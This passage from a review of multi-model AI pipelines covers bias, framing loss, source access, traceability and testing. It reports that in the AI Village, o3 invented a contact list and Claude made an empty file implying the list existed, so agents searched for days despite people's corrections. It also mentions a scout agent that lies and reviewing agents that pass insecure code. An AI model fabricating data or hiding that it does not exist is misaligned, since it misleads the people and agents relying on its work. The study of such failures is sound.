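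Few studies directly compare bias in mixed and uniform groups. In the layered networks that Li and colleagues built, bias grew less in the mixed group than with GPT-4o mini alone but more than with DeepSeek-R1 alone, so using DeepSeek-R1 throughout would have been the best choice. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites this result in concluding that combining providers is not an established way to reduce bias. That conclusion is fair, although the result covers only one pair of models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compares how much the agents' texts still varied in meaning late in a run. The texts from three mixed-model runs varied less than those from runs with Phi-4 or a small GPT-4 model alone, and about as much as those from runs with DeepSeek-V3 alone.

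Ganesh and colleagues tried mixing models in code writing and peer review as well as in their hiring panel. In the coding task, one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it over five rounds. The reviews cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some flaws, such as sending users to a web address that an attacker can choose, became more common in the code that reviewers rated fit for use. In the peer-review task, agents reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The gap in average scores between research areas widened from round to round, and the same areas fared worse whichever model did the reviewing.

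Both problems also appeared when different models filled the roles, and Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models brings no noticeable benefit. Their results show that mixing does not eliminate the problems, but are less decisive about whether it reduces them slightly.

A mixed group of models went wrong in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025 and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name implied that the list existed, without pointing out that it didn't, and other agents took the file as proof. Four agents spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist.

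Varying the agents' settings may be an easier alternative to varying the models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that, when recommending investments and judging other models' answers, agents with different temperatures showed less bias and performed better than agents that all shared one. In the majority-following equation, agents with different temperatures differ in how closely they follow a majority, so the group responds less sharply and is less likely to tip. Ganesh and colleagues found no benefit from rerunning their groups with new random seeds, but those reruns kept every agent's settings the same.

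The evidence supports mixing models mainly as a defence against material that works on one model. To avoid a slant, a builder would probably do better to measure each candidate's leaning on the topic and pick models that lean only slightly. Pairing models with opposite leanings is riskier, because the chain equation predicts that the text will end closer to the leaning of the model that rewrites it last.

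### Letting later models see the source

The builder must also decide how much each model reads. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what a pipeline loses when each stage sees only the previous stage's output. The experiment split math problems across several calls to the same model. In the main version, which had four stages, the first listed the quantities and the question, the second wrote arithmetic expressions, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

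In the strict condition, every stage after the first received only the previous output and a statement that it didn't have the original problem. In the full condition, software added the original problem to each stage's input and left the stage's instructions unchanged. The "tax" is the full pipeline's accuracy minus the strict pipeline's.

Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models on 200 problems each from the MATH-500 and GSM-Hard collections. Gemma 3 12B lost the most. It solved 79.5% of the MATH-500 problems in a single call, 15.0% in the strict pipeline and 55.5% in the full one. Seeing the problem again therefore recovered 40.5 points, or 63% of the loss from splitting the task. The median share recovered was also 63% across 322 combinations of model, pipeline and task in which a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points. Of the 20 models compared in the four-stage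 pipeline, 17 showed a statistically clear tax on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

None of the three models tested became more accurate when shown the GSM-Hard problems with nearly every word replaced by blanks, so extra text alone didn't help. Showing half of the problem also recovered almost no accuracy, so an excerpt may be a poor substitute for the source.

The instructions for writing a hand-off also affected the tax. In a three-stage version, Gemma's tax was 36.5 points when one stage passed on a list of the quantities and the question. Telling that stage to include "every relationship stated between them" cut the tax to 7.0 points. When the stage wrote prose instead of a list, the tax was 11.5 points without that phrase and 4.5 with it.

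If only one later stage can see the source, the best choice may be a stage after information has been lost, even though more of the pipeline depends on an earlier stage's output. Bu and colleagues tested this in pipelines where the second hand-off lost information and the first did not. For all seven models, showing the problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage was 0.5 to 7 points worse than showing it to neither. A more detailed rule for predicting which stage would lose most failed a preregistered test, so builders need to measure each stage. In the briefing example, the first model condenses the source documents, so both later models come after the loss and either could benefit from seeing them.

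Giving models access to the source could also limit how much framing they inherit. If the first briefing omits a survey in which staff opposed the plan, a later model can restore it only if it has the survey too. In the chain equation, the original's weight stays above about half when every receiver sees the original.

However, accuracy is not the same as stance. A maths problem contains what a model needs to reach one correct answer, while policy documents can support several summaries and may be slanted themselves. If the source calls the plan a "return to the office", a later model may reintroduce that wording. It also still reads the slanted briefing. In Li and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question along with the earlier reasoning, and bias usually grew anyway. Those questions contained little that could correct a bias, so source documents with evidence on both sides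 might help more. Researchers could test this by repeating Bu and colleagues' experiment and scoring the stance of the final text.

The benefit may also be smaller outside mathematics. On the letter puzzle LastLetter, the tax was lower than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons. The full four-stage pipeline was still 12 points less accurate on average than a single call, so a builder should first check whether one model can do the whole job.

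Reid and colleagues recommend two other controls on what models read. One is to have agents give their first answers before they see anyone else's. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that much of a peer's influence occurs before the receiver writes anything. The other is a structured hand-off, in which each agent fills in a fixed form. In their example, an employee asks for a trip to Sydney without naming a departure airport. A booking agent that receives the request as a sentence assumes an airport, while one that receives a form with the departure field empty asks which airport to use.

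A form leaves less room for loaded wording, but Bu and colleagues' results suggest that lists can lose the connections between facts. The choice of fields can also frame a subject. A briefing form with a box for the drawbacks of home working and none for its benefits would slant every summary based on it.

### Tracing a change to one model

Records can help a builder find out which model introduced a problem. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) saved the answer at every stage of a three-stage pipeline. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after reading the proposal, and a critic reviewed both. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions each.

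A stage repairs an error if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and does harm if it does the reverse. If the final answer is wrong, the error is attributed to the last stage that changed a right answer to a wrong one, or to the planner if no stage was ever right. Claude had a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25% as executor, while GPT-4o had rates of 5.2% and 0.9% as critic.

These rates partly reflect which model's work each one received. GPT-4o was the least accurate planner, with an error rate of 40.5% on one set of questions. As executor, Claude worked from GPT-4o's plans in one of its three arrangements, while Gemini never did and so had fewer mistakes to repair. The figures are therefore weak evidence for Barrak's advice about which model to use in each role.

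Barrak also credits structured, recorded hand-offs with raising accuracy by up to 36 points over simple pipelines. The largest gain came when three copies of Claude answered programming questions, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But Claude was already right 96% of the time as planner, before any hand-off, compared with 54% when it answered alone. So most of the gain probably came from how Barrak prompted the first stage or read its answers.

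The method requires a known right answer, which a stance doesn't have. A builder could instead save every version of a text and rerun each stage with a neutral version of its input as a baseline. If the minister's summary still favours home working after a neutral briefing, later models introduced at least part of the lean. If the lean disappears, it came from the first briefing. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what each agent inferred from its input, but models' explanations often omit what influenced their output, so saved texts are better evidence.

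### When no one sees the whole path

Only someone who holds every version can rerun every stage. Reid and colleagues wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026, and it sorts systems by who governs the agents:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can record every exchange.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents.
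- In open environments, no authority covers everyone, so organisations should distrust unknown agents by default and verify each interaction.

Reid and colleagues warn that a customer or supplier may be using an agent where the builder of a system expected a person. Suppose a consultancy's agent writes a briefing on home working, and a government department's agent summarises it in a paragraph for the minister. The department doesn't have the instructions and drafts behind the briefing, and the consultancy never sees the paragraph, so neither can work out alone where a slant began.

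Tracing can fail even with full access. The log may be incomplete, or too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. In other cases there is no decisive step, because many reasonable actions together caused the harm, as when a briefing loses one hedge at each of five stages. Better logs can't solve that problem, so Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will answer for the result.

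They also recommend giving each agent a lasting identity, so that records show which one acted, and labelling files as generated or verified. Such a label might have exposed the empty contact list in the AI Village. These controls work between organisations only if the parties agree to use them and share the relevant records. The framework draws on research and consultation with industry, but doesn't test how well its controls work together.

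### Testing the whole system

Testing each model separately can miss a slant that builds up between them. Suppose a builder accepts any model that shifts support for home working by less than 5 points, and each of three models shifts it by 4 points in the same direction. All three pass, but together they could shift it by 12.

The way agents interact can also change how biased they become. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that cooperation and debate more than doubled stereotypical bias among GPT-4o mini agents, while competition slightly reduced it. Among Qwen agents, however, competition increased bias the most. A builder who tested only one of these models, or one kind of interaction, could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another.

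Groups can even fail at tasks that each member could do alone if it had all the facts. Anthropic had groups of four Claude agents choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, and facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

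For the home-working example, a with-and-without test would start from one set of source documents. Researchers would write two briefings with the same facts and length, one in favour of home working and one neutral, and pass each through the second and third models. They would then repeat both runs, giving the later models the source documents as well. In a fifth condition, the third model would summarise the documents without any briefing, to show its own leaning.

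People or models that don't know which condition produced a summary would then score its stance. The researchers would also check which facts remained. To test whether values transfer, they would ask the third model about sick leave, which the briefing doesn't mention. To test for unsafe framing, they could add the proposal to secretly switch on home workers' cameras and see whether the later models remove it.

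In the invented example from the opening section, the briefing's stance made a 12-point difference, which 400 runs per condition would be enough to detect. Testing whether access to the source halves that effect takes more runs, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. The researchers would need roughly 1,050 runs in each of the four briefing conditions just to reduce the margin of error to 6 points. They should spread these runs over many topics and briefings, since even a thousand runs with one briefing don't reliably predict the results with another.

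To test a relay in which a person carries text between models, researchers would randomly give participants the slanted or the neutral briefing. Participants would then produce the minister's paragraph with a second model, using it however they liked, while software recorded what they pasted, cut and typed. Afterwards, researchers would rerun the second model with each participant's instructions but replace the pasted passage with its counterpart from the other briefing.

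If the output changed when the pasted text was replaced with a neutral version, that would show the effect of the pasted text. If participants who had read the slanted briefing still got more favourable paragraphs with the neutral text, the briefing must have influenced what they asked for or chose to paste. Rerunning each case many times would reduce the effect of the model's randomness, but many participants would still be needed because people differ in what they copy.

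### What the precautions cost

Giving a model access to the source adds few tokens when the source is short. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the full pipelines used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict ones. But most maths problems are only a few sentences long. If a 1,000-token briefing condenses 20,000 tokens of documents, a model given both reads 21 times as much text as one given only the briefing.

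Barrak's record-keeping pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the median response time rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest settings to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest. Much of the increase probably comes from calling three models in turn, so adding records to an existing pipeline should result in less extra cost and delay.

Making receivers more sceptical can also cause them to dismiss good input. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An instruction to distrust other agents might have helped the Sonnet models, but it would probably hurt a group in which one agent has the decisive fact and the others need to believe it.

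A civil servant who tells the second model to discount the first model's opinions could similarly lose a sound warning about the plan's cost. A test of the system should therefore include some briefings with unusual but correct claims, and count how often the later models drop those claims.
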